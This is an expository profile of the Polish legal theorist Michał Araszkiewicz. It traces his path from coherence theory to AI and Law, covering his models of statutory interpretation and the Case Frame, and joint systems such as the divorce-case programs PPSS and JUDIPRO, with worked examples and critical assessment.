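# Michał Araszkiewicz: career and work in AI and Law

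## Who is Michał Araszkiewicz, and how did legal training lead to AI and Law?

Michał Araszkiewicz is a Polish legal theorist and practising lawyer who works on computer models of legal reasoning. He is an assistant professor in the Department of Legal Theory at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, where he received his doctorate in law in 2010. Much of his published work is about how judges get from the text of a statute to a decision, and how far a formal model or a computer program can reproduce that reasoning.

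His Polish rank is *adiunkt*, a regular university post that combines research and teaching and is usually held by someone with a doctorate. IAAIL's *Michal Araszkiewicz (Secretary-Treasurer)* (2023), a profile from the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, and Copernicus Festival's *Michał Araszkiewicz* translate it as "assistant professor". INPRIS's *Michał Araszkiewicz*, from a Polish institute for law and society, translates it as "adjunct lecturer", which can mislead American readers, for whom an adjunct is usually a part-timer hired by the course.

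### Legal theory and AI and Law

Legal theory is the study of what law is and how legal rules, interpretation and argument work across all branches of law. In *Artificial Intelligence and (Human Rights) Law*, his slides for a March 2022 seminar, Araszkiewicz (2022) treated how a judge reached a decision as a question for psychology and cognitive science, and whether the decision is well justified as a question for legal theory.

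The same slides divide judicial reasoning into five problems. As an invented example, suppose a statute punishes anyone who takes another person's "thing", and a man has been running his heating off his neighbour's electricity. First, the court has to find the provision that applies and is in force. Second, it has to establish what the man did. Third, it has to decide whether "thing" covers electricity. Fourth, it has to decide whether the facts, described in the statute's terms, fall under the statute. Fifth, it has to determine the penalty or other consequence. Most of Araszkiewicz's research concerns the third problem, interpreting the statute, and the arguments lawyers give for one reading over another.

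That emphasis suits Poland, where he works. Poland has a civil law system, which rests mainly on statutes, and earlier judgments usually persuade later courts but do not formally bind them. In a common law system such as England's, a lawyer can often argue that the present case resembles a binding precedent. A Polish lawyer may also cite earlier judgments, but must ultimately base the argument on the wording of a statute.

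AI and Law is the research field concerned with modelling legal knowledge and reasoning on computers. Araszkiewicz includes three activities in it: building such models, designing systems that help lawyers with particular tasks, and using law as a testing ground for computational models in general. He warns against confusing the field with what he calls "Law and AI", the study of the legal implications of intelligent systems. A program that constructs arguments for and against the man with the stolen electricity belongs to AI and Law, while the question of who pays when a driverless car injures a pedestrian belongs to Law and AI. Araszkiewicz has published on both, but the modelling work came first and makes up far more of his output.

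In his slides, Araszkiewicz dates the idea of a legal expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules to the facts of a case, to 1970. Rule-based programs dominated the 1980s. HYPO, a program that argued from past cases, appeared in 1987, and in the later 1990s researchers turned to systems that represent arguments and counterarguments. By his account, machine learning has dominated since 2010. He published his first paper at a major AI and Law conference that same year, but it belonged to the older tradition of explicit models of reasoning, which he has mostly stayed with since.

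### Doctoral training, 2006–2012

The earliest dated entry in Araszkiewicz's education is the European Doctoral College, a doctoral programme linking Kraków with Heidelberg and Mainz in Germany. He attended from 2006 to 2009, according to his department's staff page at Jagiellonian University, *Michał Araszkiewicz, dr*. No record shows whether he lived in Germany during any of that time. The published biographies begin with doctoral study or the doctorate itself. He presumably had a master's degree by 2006, since Polish doctoral programmes normally require one for entry, but its date, subject and university are unknown.

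During his doctoral years, Araszkiewicz held a scholarship from Poland's Minister of Science and Higher Education (2008/2009) and received another from the Ryoichi Sasakawa Young Leaders Fellowship Fund (SYLFF) in 2009. The Jagiellonian University page connects the SYLFF scholarship with Maastricht in the Netherlands, but there is no public information on who hosted him there, how long he stayed, or what he worked on. No later research stay abroad is documented. He has since published with many foreign colleagues, but co-authorship is not evidence of a visit.

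He defended his dissertation in February 2010. The details are in a footnote to Araszkiewicz (2010), *Koherencyjny model rozumowań prawniczych* ("A Coherence Model of Legal Reasoning"). The dissertation was then unpublished. Its English title began *The Concept of Coherence in Legal Argumentation* and went on to mention European private law and the Europeanisation of national private law. The legal theorist Tomasz Gizbert-Studnicki supervised it. He and Araszkiewicz published an article in 2011 on Robert Alexy's theory of fundamental rights, and later edited *Wykładnia prawa i inne zagadnienia teorii prawa* ("Legal Interpretation and Other Issues in Legal Theory"), a volume for the seventieth birthday of another Kraków theorist, Krzysztof Płeszka.

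In 2011 the dissertation earned a distinction, roughly an honourable mention, in the annual doctoral thesis competition run by the Polish law journal *Państwo i Prawo* ("State and Law"). In both 2011 and 2012, the Foundation for Polish Science gave Araszkiewicz its START scholarship for early-career researchers.

It is unclear when he joined the department. The 2010 article lists the university under his name but no post. The earliest dated evidence of the post is the contributor's note in Araszkiewicz and Šavelka's *Coherence*, a 2013 collection of essays. He may well have started some years earlier.

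### From coherence to computers

None of the biographies explains why Araszkiewicz, a doctoral student in legal theory, took up artificial intelligence. The account below is an inference from his publications and their order.

The department's list of his publications starts in 2009 with a Polish paper on the conclusiveness of legal rules, meaning whether a rule settles a case once its conditions are met. The entries for 2010 include a Polish chapter on whether legal questions have one right answer and on coherence as a way of justifying decisions. They also include two English chapters, one on slippery slope arguments against physician-assisted suicide and the other on genetic engineering and distributive justice. The last item for 2010 is a paper on balancing legal principles, given at JURIX, the annual conference of the Dutch-based Foundation for Legal Knowledge Based Systems.

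The coherence article shows that Araszkiewicz had already moved from legal theory into computing before the end of 2010, when the titles of his publications alone would suggest a sudden change. It also shows roughly why he moved.

It starts from a problem within legal theory, namely what makes the conclusion of a legal argument justified. Araszkiewicz sorts the existing answers into two families and criticizes both. Deductive models treat a judgment as a syllogism, such as "Whoever steals ought to be punished; Adam stole; so Adam ought to be punished." An old objection, known as Jørgensen's dilemma, is that logic deals with sentences that are true or false and norms are neither, yet people plainly reason with norms. Araszkiewicz thinks logicians have largely resolved it. He is less satisfied with the answers to a second objection, that such models are trivial. Anyone who knows elementary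 logic can check that the argument about Adam is valid, but the hard questions are which rule applies, what counts as stealing and what Adam did, and these have to be settled before the syllogism can be written.

Non-deductive models rely on acceptance or agreement instead. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman appealed to a "universal audience", and Alexy to the conditions of an ideal, undistorted discussion. But if one theorist claims that the universal audience would accept a conclusion and another denies it, neither has a workable way of showing the other wrong.

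So he wanted a model that gave an exact test for a justified conclusion without reducing legal reasoning to deduction. He found one outside law, in the work of Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist. Thagard treats reasoning as the problem of dividing a set of statements, some of which support each other while others conflict, into those to accept and those to reject. Two statements that support each other should be accepted or rejected together, and if two conflict, one should be accepted and the other rejected. Usually no division satisfies every pair, so each pair is given a weight, and the best division is the one that satisfies the greatest total weight. A conclusion is justified, in the fullest sense, if it is among the statements accepted in the best division.

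For a lawsuit, the set must contain two conclusions, that the claim succeeds and that it fails, which can never both be accepted. The set also includes the statutes, values, doctrines and earlier rulings that support one or the other. Araszkiewicz applied this outline to continental courts deciding questions of law, using civil proceedings as his example, and did not cover fact-finding. He thought it could be adapted to common law courts.

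A computer can work on Thagard's sorting problem because the problem translates readily into an artificial neural network. Each statement becomes a unit, with excitatory links between statements that support each other and inhibitory links between those that conflict. The researcher sets the starting activations and weights, and the program updates the units repeatedly until the network settles. Statements whose units finish above a threshold count as accepted. If the network reaches a different conclusion from the court, the algorithm may be faulty or the researcher may have chosen bad weights, but Araszkiewicz argues that the court may also have made an error in its reasoning. He wanted such programs to help lawyers think and scholars analyse judgments, not to replace judges.

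He also saw that lawyers do not put numbers on their arguments, and proposed an alternative in which the parties play an argument game before the judge and claim only that one consideration outweighs another. This is closer to what happens in court but somewhat less computationally efficient.

The passage most relevant to his later career is his reply to an objection he raises against his own proposal. The objection is that if the network and the computation are removed, what remains is a piece of Alexy's theory of legal argument without its philosophical foundations. Araszkiewicz does not really dispute this, but answers that the network is new. In a syllogism the conclusion comes at the end of a chain, whereas in the network it is linked directly to many elements, so removing one of them may overturn it even where no logical dependence between them has been shown. By his own account, the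 borrowing from cognitive science and computing set his proposal apart from existing legal theory.

In the footnotes, he cites Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, two leading figures in AI and Law, to show that logic can handle norms. He also draws on Amalia Amaya's paper about formal models of coherence, published in the field's main journal. He seems to have read this literature because it dealt with problems he already had.

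The article also helps date Araszkiewicz's turn to computing. According to a footnote, the dissertation had already set out the model and defended it at length. If that includes the neural network, he turned to computing during his doctoral years, before February 2010, and the JURIX paper only brought the work to a new audience. The article is an outline, though. It reports no working program, and its catalogue of legal arguments comes from the theoretical literature because an analysis of actual judgments would not fit in the space.

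After that he moved into the field quickly. In 2011 he had a paper on analogy at ICAIL, the international association's conference, in Pittsburgh that June. He and Jaromír Šavelka, then at Masaryk University in Brno, also ran a workshop there on artificial intelligence, coherence and judicial reasoning. They credit the idea and the encouragement to four established researchers, Tom van Engers, Burkhard Schäfer, Sartor and Kevin Ashley, who had built HYPO. The 2013 book grew out of the workshop. Its introduction cautions against assuming that ideas about coherence always start in philosophy, pass to legal theory and end up in software, since influence has run in several directions. Araszkiewicz's own path fits that caution fairly well, since he took his formal tools from cognitive science and used them on a question from legal theory.

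### Teaching and present rank

His teaching covers both sides of this background. His undated Jagiellonian University page, which includes publications up to 2023, lists many basic courses, including introduction to jurisprudence, logic for law students, and practical logic and legislative technique for students of administration. He also runs a workshop with Płeszka on how theories of interpretation bear on legal practice.

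Two of his courses are closer to his research. He lectures on artificial intelligence and law to full-time and part-time law students, though it is unclear from the course title how much of the material is about modelling legal reasoning and how much is about the law of AI. He also teaches a course in English called "Case Based Reasoning. Resolution of Legal Disputes". Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by comparing it with solved ones, as HYPO did and as lawyers in common law countries do with precedents. Poland is a civil law country, but its courts do consult earlier judgments, and several of Araszkiewicz's later papers concern the use of past cases in interpreting statutes.

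As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a change in his rank and no record of a habilitation, the higher degree Polish academics can take after the doctorate.

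## What are the main ideas in Araszkiewicz's models of legal reasoning?

Until about 2013, Araszkiewicz modelled legal reasoning using the coherence model he had built on Thagard's theory. Since then he has mostly modelled the arguments lawyers give for one reading of a statute over another, and what they can take from earlier cases when making those arguments.

### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

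Thagard's sorting problem has a compact formula. A positive link holds if its two claims end up on the same side, a negative link if they end up on opposite sides, and the score of a division into accepted claims *A* and rejected claims *R* is the total weight of the links that hold:

$$W(A,R)=\sum_{(i,j)\in C^{+}(A,R)} w_{ij}+\sum_{(i,j)\in C^{-}(A,R)} w_{ij}$$

Here $C^{+}(A,R)$ contains the positive links that hold under the division, $C^{-}(A,R)$ contains the negative ones that hold, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between claims *i* and *j*. The most coherent division is the one with the highest score.

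In his 2010 JURIX paper, Araszkiewicz used a network of constraints to rework Alexy's account of balancing. Alexy divides legal norms into rules, which a court applies by fitting the facts under them, and principles, such as privacy or free expression, which a court must weigh against each other. The more a decision harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy's Weight Formula expresses this as a quotient of numbers. Araszkiewicz thought the formula left many questions open and that a network would make the structure of balancing easier to see.

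In an invented example, a politician sues a newspaper for printing details of an illness. Privacy supports outcome D, that the newspaper must pay damages, and free expression supports outcome N, that it need not. The constitution protects both principles, so each has a strong positive link to it. The constitution always stays in the accepted set. The table compares three divisions.

| Link | Weight | Accept D and both principles | Accept N and both principles | Accept D and privacy, reject free expression |
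|---|---|---|---|---|
| D conflicts with N | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy supports D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Free expression supports N | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Constitution supports privacy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Constitution supports free expression | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **16** | **15** | **14** |

The politician wins, but free expression stays in the accepted set. Rejecting it would gain 2 points, because free expression and N would then both be rejected, but lose the 4 points from its link to the constitution. Lawyers think of balancing in much the same way: a principle that is outweighed in one case is still law and may prevail in another. The margin is small, though. If the link between free expression and N had a weight of 4 instead of 2, the newspaper would win by 17 to 16, and no statute specifies which weight is right.

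Only four claims can move in this example, so there are 16 divisions to compare. Each additional movable claim doubles that number, so larger problems need approximate methods such as the neural network in Araszkiewicz's coherence article. He thought existing programs for other kinds of coherence could be adapted to balancing, but described his own analysis as mainly conceptual.

A researcher who wants to apply this to a real judgment has to decide where the claims and links come from. In *Two Methods for Representing Judicial Reasoning in the Framework of Coherence* (2011), Šavelka and Araszkiewicz compared a top-down method with a bottom-up one. Roughly, the first starts from a general theory of legal argument and the second from what the judge wrote. In 2012 they tried a refined version on *Popov v Hayashi*, a Californian dispute over a valuable baseball. Popov had the ball in his glove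 for a moment before a crowd knocked him down, and Hayashi picked it up. The court ordered the ball sold and the proceeds split equally. Šavelka and Araszkiewicz tied their network closely to the text of the decision. They considered it a major improvement on earlier versions but did not claim that it was finished.

Araszkiewicz assessed the theory in *Limits of Constraint Satisfaction Theory of Coherence as a Theory of (Legal) Reasoning*, his chapter in the 2013 collection he edited with Šavelka. He still calls it a promising basis for modelling arguments about norms, but says it must first overcome some important technical objections. These concern how to represent arguments, and the relations between them, in a network that has only claims and links.

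This is hard because the links are symmetric, whereas an argument runs from premises to a conclusion. A simple network also has no way to attach a claim to a link, so it cannot represent undercutting, which means attacking the step from a premise to a conclusion. For example, suppose a witness says that a traffic light was red, and then turns out to be colour-blind. The colour-blindness weakens the connection between the testimony and the colour of the light, but the witness still said it and the light may still have been red. Araszkiewicz considered putting the claims and links into a stricter logical language, and extending the constraints in a way that others had already tried in formal models of argument.

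He also observes that the theory is not "constructive", because it has no procedure for adding new claims to the initial set. A network can therefore sort only the considerations a researcher has put into it. This is a serious gap for practising lawyers, since finding the argument is often most of their work.

### The turn to statutory interpretation

These limits may explain why Araszkiewicz moved away from constraint satisfaction, although the only evidence is the order of his publications. The Jagiellonian University list has five titles containing "constraint satisfaction" from 2010 to 2013 and none from 2014 to 2021. The change was gradual, since a 2012 chapter had already applied coherence to the doctrine of consistent interpretation, under which national courts in the European Union read national law in line with EU law as far as they can. He later returned to balancing in *Tipping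 the Scales* (Araszkiewicz and Zurek 2026).

The new programme starts with *Towards Systematic Research on Statutory Interpretation in AI and Law* (Araszkiewicz 2013). His later papers cite it for a simple way to write an interpretation as a relation between sets. For example, interpreting "thing" in a theft statute to cover electricity means that the set of objects the word refers to includes electricity. Other interpretations may equate two sets or exclude one from the other.

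An interpretation also needs a justification, and lawyers usually rely on interpretive canons, the accepted grounds for reading a statute in a particular way. Linguistic canons appeal to the wording, systemic canons to the rest of the legal system, and teleological canons to the purpose of the rule. In the electricity case, a defence lawyer could use a linguistic canon to argue that a "thing" is something you can pick up. The prosecutor could reply that the statute exists to protect property and that electricity costs money.

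In *An Argumentation Framework for Contested Cases of Statutory Interpretation* (2016), Walton and Sartor, with Fabrizio Macagno, turned such arguments into a general argumentation scheme, a template with premises and a conclusion. The major premise is that an expression should have a particular reading if that reading satisfies the condition of a canon. The minor premise is that the reading satisfies the condition. The conclusion is that the expression should have that reading, unless a better argument defeats it.

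Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard ways of testing whether an argument of that type holds up. Walton, Sartor and Macagno gave three general questions for all the canons. In *Critical Questions to Argumentation Schemes in Statutory Interpretation* (2021), Araszkiewicz wrote separate sets for individual canons, including the appeal to precedent. Separate sets make sense because an argument from ordinary language and an argument from purpose go wrong in different ways. He later wrote that a specific question can give a more definite reason for rejecting a reading than a general one.

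### Choosing between canons

Even after critical questions have been asked, a good argument from language may conflict with a good argument from purpose. Traditionally, interpreters consider language first, then the legal system, then purpose, and need a special reason for each step away from the wording. In *A Hybrid Model of Argument Concerning Preferences Between Statutory Interpretation Canons* (2022), Araszkiewicz doubts that courts now follow this order. He writes that lawyers in many jurisdictions regard it as obsolete, especially for statutes that implement EU law, where purpose carries more weight. Outside some specific contexts, interpreters choose between canons by weighing reasons.

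He proposed to model that weighing with factors, as HYPO and its successor CATO did for past cases. In those programs, a factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. Most of Araszkiewicz's factors instead describe the legal provision. He lists eight that favour linguistic canons over teleological (purpose-based) ones, such as that the expression imposes a sanction, restricts a person's liberty, or belongs to an exception to a general rule. Another nine favour teleological canons, such as that the expression grants a right, or that the regulation implements EU law or concerns human rights. A lawyer can cite any past case that shares at least one factor with the present one and argue that the court should prefer the same canons.

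Araszkiewicz illustrates this with two invented towns. Wooferton bans people from entering public buildings with dogs. A court decides that "dogs" means dogs kept for company or entertainment, so assistance dogs may enter. It prefers the rule's purpose to its plain language because the rule concerns human rights and constitutional values. Neighboring Cat Hill bans "any animals dangerous to children, including dogs and cats" from its playground. The plain reading excludes only dangerous dogs and cats, while the purposive reading excludes all dogs and cats. Araszkiewicz thinks a lawyer could persuasively cite the Wooferton decision to support the purposive reading.

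This analogy is weaker than it looks because the purposive reading narrowed a prohibition in Wooferton but widens one in Cat Hill. A lawyer for a cat owner would surely distinguish the cases on that ground, and the list has separate factors for the two situations. The formal record of Wooferton includes the factor for extensive readings, although the text introducing it describes a restrictive reading, which looks like a slip. Without that factor, the two cases share four factors instead of five. The scheme requires only one shared factor, so the argument can still be made, but the counterargument is stronger than it appears from the notation.

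### Where interpretations come from

All these models start from readings that somebody has already proposed. In *Conceptual Structures in Statutory Interpretation* (2023), Araszkiewicz turned to how lawyers arrive at those readings, a question close to the gap he had found in the coherence theory ten years earlier. He thinks the whole process is computationally intractable, and tries to isolate a part that a model can handle.

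That part is the structure of the concept a lawyer attaches to a word. Cognitive scientists disagree about what concepts are like. On the classical view a concept is a definition, and on the prototype view people classify things by how closely they resemble typical examples. A third view, the "theory-theory", compares concepts to small scientific theories that explain and predict. Araszkiewicz does not choose between them, since different statutory terms may have different structures. He describes a structure by three features:

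- whether the concept supplies necessary conditions, sufficient conditions, both or neither;
- what sort of scale it uses, from plain categories to measured quantities;
- whether a lawyer can apply it alone or needs other concepts from the same area of law.

"Adult", defined as a person aged 18 or over, has a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, uses a measured quantity, and depends little on other concepts. "Reasonable care" is at the other extreme. Many words could be given either kind of structure. If "family" is strictly defined to require marriage, a lawyer can exclude an unmarried couple by pointing to the one missing condition. If it is applied by resemblance, the couple may qualify because they share a home, money and children. Araszkiewicz argues that the choice of structure can make an argument much harder to refute, sometimes practically impossible.

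### The Case Frame

The 2022 model uses past cases only to choose between canons. In *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, Araszkiewicz (2024) extends their use to everything a lawyer in a civil law system might want from an earlier judgment. He argues that representing a case by its factors makes sense in common law systems, because lawyers there compare the facts of one case with those of another. In a civil law court, once the evidence has settled the facts, the dispute usually moves to what the words of the rule mean, so a lawyer searching earlier judgments wants to know how a court interpreted those words and why.

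The Case Frame is a form for recording this. The idea of a frame, a structure with named slots to fill in, goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Araszkiewicz keeps his version free of any philosophical theory of meaning, reasoning that lawyers typically have no training in such theories and do not rely on them. He works from what judges write.

His worked example is a judgment of Poland's Supreme Administrative Court about an income tax exemption meant to improve a region's economy. The exemption depended on a company "incurring the cost". The tax authority took this to mean actually incurring it, presumably by paying. The company argued that documenting the cost and recording it in its books was enough. If a company books an invoice in December and pays it in February, the two readings could put the cost in different tax years.

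| Part of the Case Frame | Main entries for the tax case |
|---|---|
| 1. Case data | Poland; Supreme Administrative Court; II FSK 2051/10; 21 April 2011; final |
| 2. Winning interpretation | "Incurring the cost", in paragraph 4 of a government regulation of 14 September 2004, means documenting and recording the cost; systemic, historical and teleological canons |
| 3. Defeated interpretation | It means incurring an actual cost; linguistic canon |
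| 4. Second-order directive and its context | A court must not rely solely on the language of a single provision and completely ignore system and function; here, coherence with accounting rules |

The second part also has slots for the facts and for the kind of interpretation. An "intensional" interpretation supplies criteria for applying the expression, and an "extensional" one names the objects or situations it covers. Later lawyers can reuse criteria directly, but they have to work out why a court listed a particular object. Araszkiewicz marks both readings in the tax case as extensional. He admits that the two kinds are hard to tell apart when the description is fairly general, and this one arguably is.

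The fourth part, the second-order directive, explains why one side won. It is a rule about the canons themselves, and may set the order in which a court turns to them or give some more weight by default. In the tax case the court took a holistic view and wanted the regulation to fit the accounting rules. Araszkiewicz finds this surprising, because textbooks teach that tax exemptions, as exceptions to a general rule, call for strict linguistic interpretation. In his own 2022 list, too, an exception is a factor in favour of linguistic interpretation. A lawyer who relied on the textbook would have misjudged this case, which is a good reason to record what courts do.

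To use a Case Frame, a lawyer fills in as much as possible of a second frame for the current dispute. If the two frames share at least one element, such as the disputed expression, the type of statute or the facts, the lawyer may argue for copying another element from the first frame to the second. This is usually the meaning of an expression, but it can also be the claim that a certain canon supports a reading, or the second-order directive. For example, a company arguing about a different tax exemption could cite the 2011 judgment for its holistic directive, even if its dispute doesn't involve the words "incurring the cost".

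One shared element is a very low bar, and most of the real testing falls to the critical questions. An opponent of the company could raise these:

- Is the shared feature relevant, and do the provisions differ in their branch of law, type or goal?
- Does another case resemble the present one more closely and point the other way?
- Does the earlier case come from the right jurisdiction and a higher court, and is the judgment final?
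- Is it too old to matter, or too recent to be well established?
- Have courts in similar cases applied a different second-order directive?

A case can also rest on an earlier one, and the frame records this reliance as a separate canon. Over time such references form what lawyers call a stable line of judicial opinion, but a Polish court is usually free to depart from it. Formal models of common law precedent generally forbid a new decision that makes the body of cases more inconsistent. Araszkiewicz drops that restriction, so his case base may contain contradictions.

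### Testing it on ten judgments

He tested the Case Frame on ten hand-annotated decisions of the Supreme Administrative Court, randomly selected from those containing the term "linguistic interpretation". For lack of space, he reports only five, giving the second-order directive and the canons behind the winning interpretation for each.

The directives vary a good deal. In I OSK 1714/10, the court allowed a departure from clear wording only in exceptional situations and for particularly important reasons. In II FSK 2801/13, it treated systemic interpretation as subsidiary to linguistic interpretation, and purposive interpretation as subsidiary to both. In II GSK 2177/11, it put linguistic and systemic interpretation first, and would look to concepts from outside the branch of law only if those methods failed. But in II OSK 725/06, it did not permit linguistic interpretation in isolation from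 purpose and function. The fifth directive, in I OSK 3106/12, covers only exceptional regulations, which a court may not extend by departing from the rules of linguistic interpretation.

Araszkiewicz considers the four general directives apparently incompatible. The clearest conflict is between II OSK 725/06 and the two decisions that treat anything beyond language as exceptional or subsidiary. Those two are probably compatible with each other. Even so, he is right that lawyers on opposite sides could each find a directive to suit them with only these five cases to cite. He had already written separate chapters on the priority of linguistic interpretation and on holistic interpretation for a 2021 commentary on legal arguments.

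The exercise shows that a person can fill in the model's slots from real Polish judgments, but he tested no software. Ten decisions are weak evidence for the model's robustness, which he says the exercise validates. He gives no score for agreement between annotators, so we do not know whether two lawyers would fill in the same frame in the same way. The sample also cannot show how often Polish courts disagree about method in general, because he searched for decisions that mention linguistic interpretation.

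In the longer term, Araszkiewicz plans to express the frames in a formal language, have software detect their elements in the text of judgments, and combine machine learning with a model of argument to help lawyers who now do this reading by hand. Poland's National Science Centre, a public research funder, supported the 2024 paper under grant 2023/49/B/HS5/00753. A follow-up on how courts reuse precedents came out at the next JURIX conference, in Turin in December 2025. Markovich, Di Caro and colleagues (2025) edited the conference proceedings, *Legal Knowledge and Information Systems*.

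## What has Araszkiewicz built and tested with others?

Araszkiewicz's joint projects are closer to working programs than the Case Frame is. Since 2013 he and his partners have designed two systems for divorce cases, a method for finding mistakes in draft statutes, a program that labels the parts of judgments, and a way to turn a piece of EU law into executable code. Only the labelling program was tested quantitatively, on 807 decisions. The others were tried on worked examples, and there is no record that parents, judges or legislative drafters have used any of them.

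### Two systems for divorce cases

When the first project began, divorcing parents in Poland who both wanted to keep parental authority had to give the court a parenting plan, an agreement on matters such as contact, schooling, money and holidays. The court accepted the plan only if it was consistent with "the well-being of the child". The law prescribed no form or content for the plan, and the parents were usually in conflict and had no legal training.

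Araszkiewicz started the Parenting Plan Support System (PPSS) in 2013 with Agata Łopatkiewicz, a doctoral researcher in education at the Jagiellonian University, and Adam Zienkiewicz, a legal theorist at the University of Warmia and Mazury in Olsztyn. Tomasz Zurek, a computer scientist then at Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin, had joined them by 2015. *Framing a Knowledge Base for a Legal Expert System* (Araszkiewicz, Łopatkiewicz and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest open account of the project. The team took an important part of the system's knowledge from thirty influential judgments of Poland's Supreme Court.

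"Well-being" is hard to program because new situations can stretch it, its meaning shifts with context, and applying it takes a value judgment. A researcher can list factors that bear on whether such a term applies, without defining the term. In CATO, a factor is either present or absent. HYPO used "dimensions", scales running from strongly for the plaintiff to strongly for the defendant. The PPSS uses both factors and dimensions, but neither favours a parent, because the question is what is good for the child.

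The parents first fill in a questionnaire on matters such as their income, the child's age and family relationships. Their answers become "environmental factors". They then choose options for each part of the plan, and the program scores the options from 0 to 9 on ten dimensions, one for each broad topic in the plan. In an early version, for example, no contact with grandparents scores 0, contact a few times a year 1, a few times a month 4, a few times a week 6, and daily contact 9. The team based the ordering on the wording of a Supreme Court ruling but conceded that the numbers might look arbitrary. A parent who disagrees with a score can give a reason, for instance that the grandparents could be a bad influence.

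Factors matter because they can change the score of the same option. The 2015 article gives an abstract example, in which the Greek letters are options and $ef_2$ is an environmental factor:

$$r_1:\ \alpha\wedge\delta\wedge\gamma\Rightarrow 3 \qquad\qquad r_3:\ \alpha\wedge\delta\wedge\gamma\wedge ef_2\Rightarrow 0$$

The three options together score 3, but if $ef_2$ is present, rules $r_1$ and $r_3$ both apply and they disagree. Araszkiewicz and colleagues resolve this with *lex specialis*, a maxim lawyers use for conflicting statutes, under which the more specific rule prevails. Rule $r_3$ has all the conditions of $r_1$ plus one more, so it prevails and the score is 0. The program can work out this ranking by itself. Adding "and not $ef_2$" to $r_1$ would also resolve the conflict, but then every rule would need a list of all the facts that could override it, which would make it unreadable.

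The maxim settles only conflicts where one rule is more specific than the other. For example, one rule may raise the score for daily contact because the child has lived with the grandparents for years, while another lowers it because they quarrel constantly with the mother. Neither rule is more specific, so somebody has to rank them using case law, common sense, an appeal to values or, failing those, by simply deciding. Writing a rule for every combination would not solve this, because ten options and factors already give 1,024 combinations, and no judgment or scientific study could justify a score for each.

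The PPSS team rejected neural networks, which Araszkiewicz had favoured in 2010, because the program was meant to persuade parents and so had to explain every step.

By October 2015, most of the system had not been built. The team had programmed only part of the module that scores options, and the bargaining module was still a theoretical model. In that model, each parent would spread 100 points over the disputed options, and the program would look for an equal distribution of preferred options that did not harm the child. The program used factors but could not yet find similar past cases and argue from them. The team tried the system on a real dispute, which Araszkiewicz, Łopatkiewicz and colleagues (2015) presented at the ICAIL conference in San Diego in *Representation of an actual divorce dispute in the parenting plan support system*. This tested whether the notation can represent a real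 case, but it can't show whether parents would reach better agreements or whether courts would accept them.

The second system, JUDIPRO, focuses on the judge rather than the parents. Araszkiewicz and Łopatkiewicz outlined it in *A Multi-Level Architecture of a Judicial Decision Support System in Divorce Proceedings* (2015). They started from epistemic contextualism, the philosophical view that whether it is true to say that somebody "knows" something depends on the speaker's context. JUDIPRO therefore states a conclusion and estimates how well justified it is in the circumstances.

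A 2016 extension gives every statement a value from −1 (its negation is fully justified) to 1 (fully justified), and does the same for every link between a reason and a conclusion. The strength of an argument is the value of the reason times the value of the link. Two arguments of strengths $a$ and $b$ for the same conclusion have a combined strength of $a+b-ab$, so each further argument adds something but the total never exceeds 1. Arguments against a conclusion combine in the same way on the negative side.

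The worked example is a divorce that reached the Appellate Court in Kraków in 2013. A Polish court may grant a divorce only if the marriage has broken down completely and irretrievably, and the test in legal doctrine is whether three bonds have ended: emotional, physical and economic. The researchers assigned numbers to three facts that count against a continuing economic bond: the husband drank (0.2), ignored the family's needs (0.4) and sold family assets (0.6). The first two combine to 0.52, and all three to 0.808. Similar calculations for the other bonds lead to a value of 0.909 for "breakdown of marriage".

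The wife had appealed because the lower court blamed both spouses. JUDIPRO's score for her guilt is −0.723, which is strongly in her favour. (The printed weights give about −0.69, but this error does not change the result.) The example does not include the appeal court's decision, so it does not test the program's accuracy. The designers also admit that they chose the weights largely arbitrarily, a problem Araszkiewicz's coherence networks had already faced. They planned to test JUDIPRO on a large body of judgments, but there is no sign that they did.

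### From interpreting statutes to finding errors in them

Zurek has been Araszkiewicz's most regular collaborator from computer science. Their work together goes back to *Modeling teleological interpretation* (2013), which presents a model of interpreting statutes by their purpose and applies it to one real case.

In *Modelling Legal Interpretation in Structured Argumentation Framework* (2018), Zurek and Araszkiewicz reconstructed a tax dispute about a housing benefit from Poland's Military Housing Agency. The statute exempted money from government agencies that the state budget financed. The recipient relied on that wording, but the tax office replied that, according to the legislative materials, the exemption was meant for entrepreneurs, and he was not one. The court sided with the recipient, holding that in tax law no other method may override the result of linguistic interpretation.

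The model gives each participant a store of knowledge, a set of preferences and a degree of authority. For example, the tax office prefers rules that bring in more tax, and the judge's statements bind everyone else. Zurek and Araszkiewicz wrote the arguments in ASPIC+, a widely used formal framework in which arguments attack and defeat one another. The judge's argument undercuts the tax office's by attacking the use of history as a method, without disputing the historical evidence. Araszkiewicz had pointed out five years before that a simple coherence network could not represent that kind of attack.

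But the court's principle goes into the model as a ready-made rule, and that rule settles the case. Modelling the 2011 judgment on "incurring the cost", where the linguistic reading lost, would have required a different rule.

From 2021 the two turned from courts to the people who write statutes. Their first paper on legislative errors is a chapter in *AI Approaches to the Complexity of Legal Systems XI-XII* (Rodríguez-Doncel, Palmirani and colleagues, 2021), a collection that Araszkiewicz co-edited. They count a provision as erroneous if every possible reading of it breaks at least one "constraining interpretive rule". These rules limit what an interpreter may do, such as the rule against treating part of a statute as superfluous. They rest on the assumption that a rational lawmaker enacts no contradictions, gaps or redundant provisions, and keeps the values behind the law coherent. An unclear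 provision is not always an error, because drafters often choose vague words on purpose, so that a statute can adapt to new circumstances, and ordinary interpretation removes many doubts.

They illustrate this with three invented provisions:

1. Licensed pubs may sell alcoholic beverages to adults.
2. Licensed restaurants may sell alcoholic beverages to adults.
3. The mayor may grant restaurants a licence to sell alcoholic beverages.

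Only the mayor can grant licences. Each provision looks fine on its own. To check them together, the drafter enters each one in a frame with slots for who acts, what they may do, with what and towards whom. On a literal reading of the third provision, no pub can get a licence, so the slot for "licensed pubs" in the first provision is empty, which is a sign that something is wrong.

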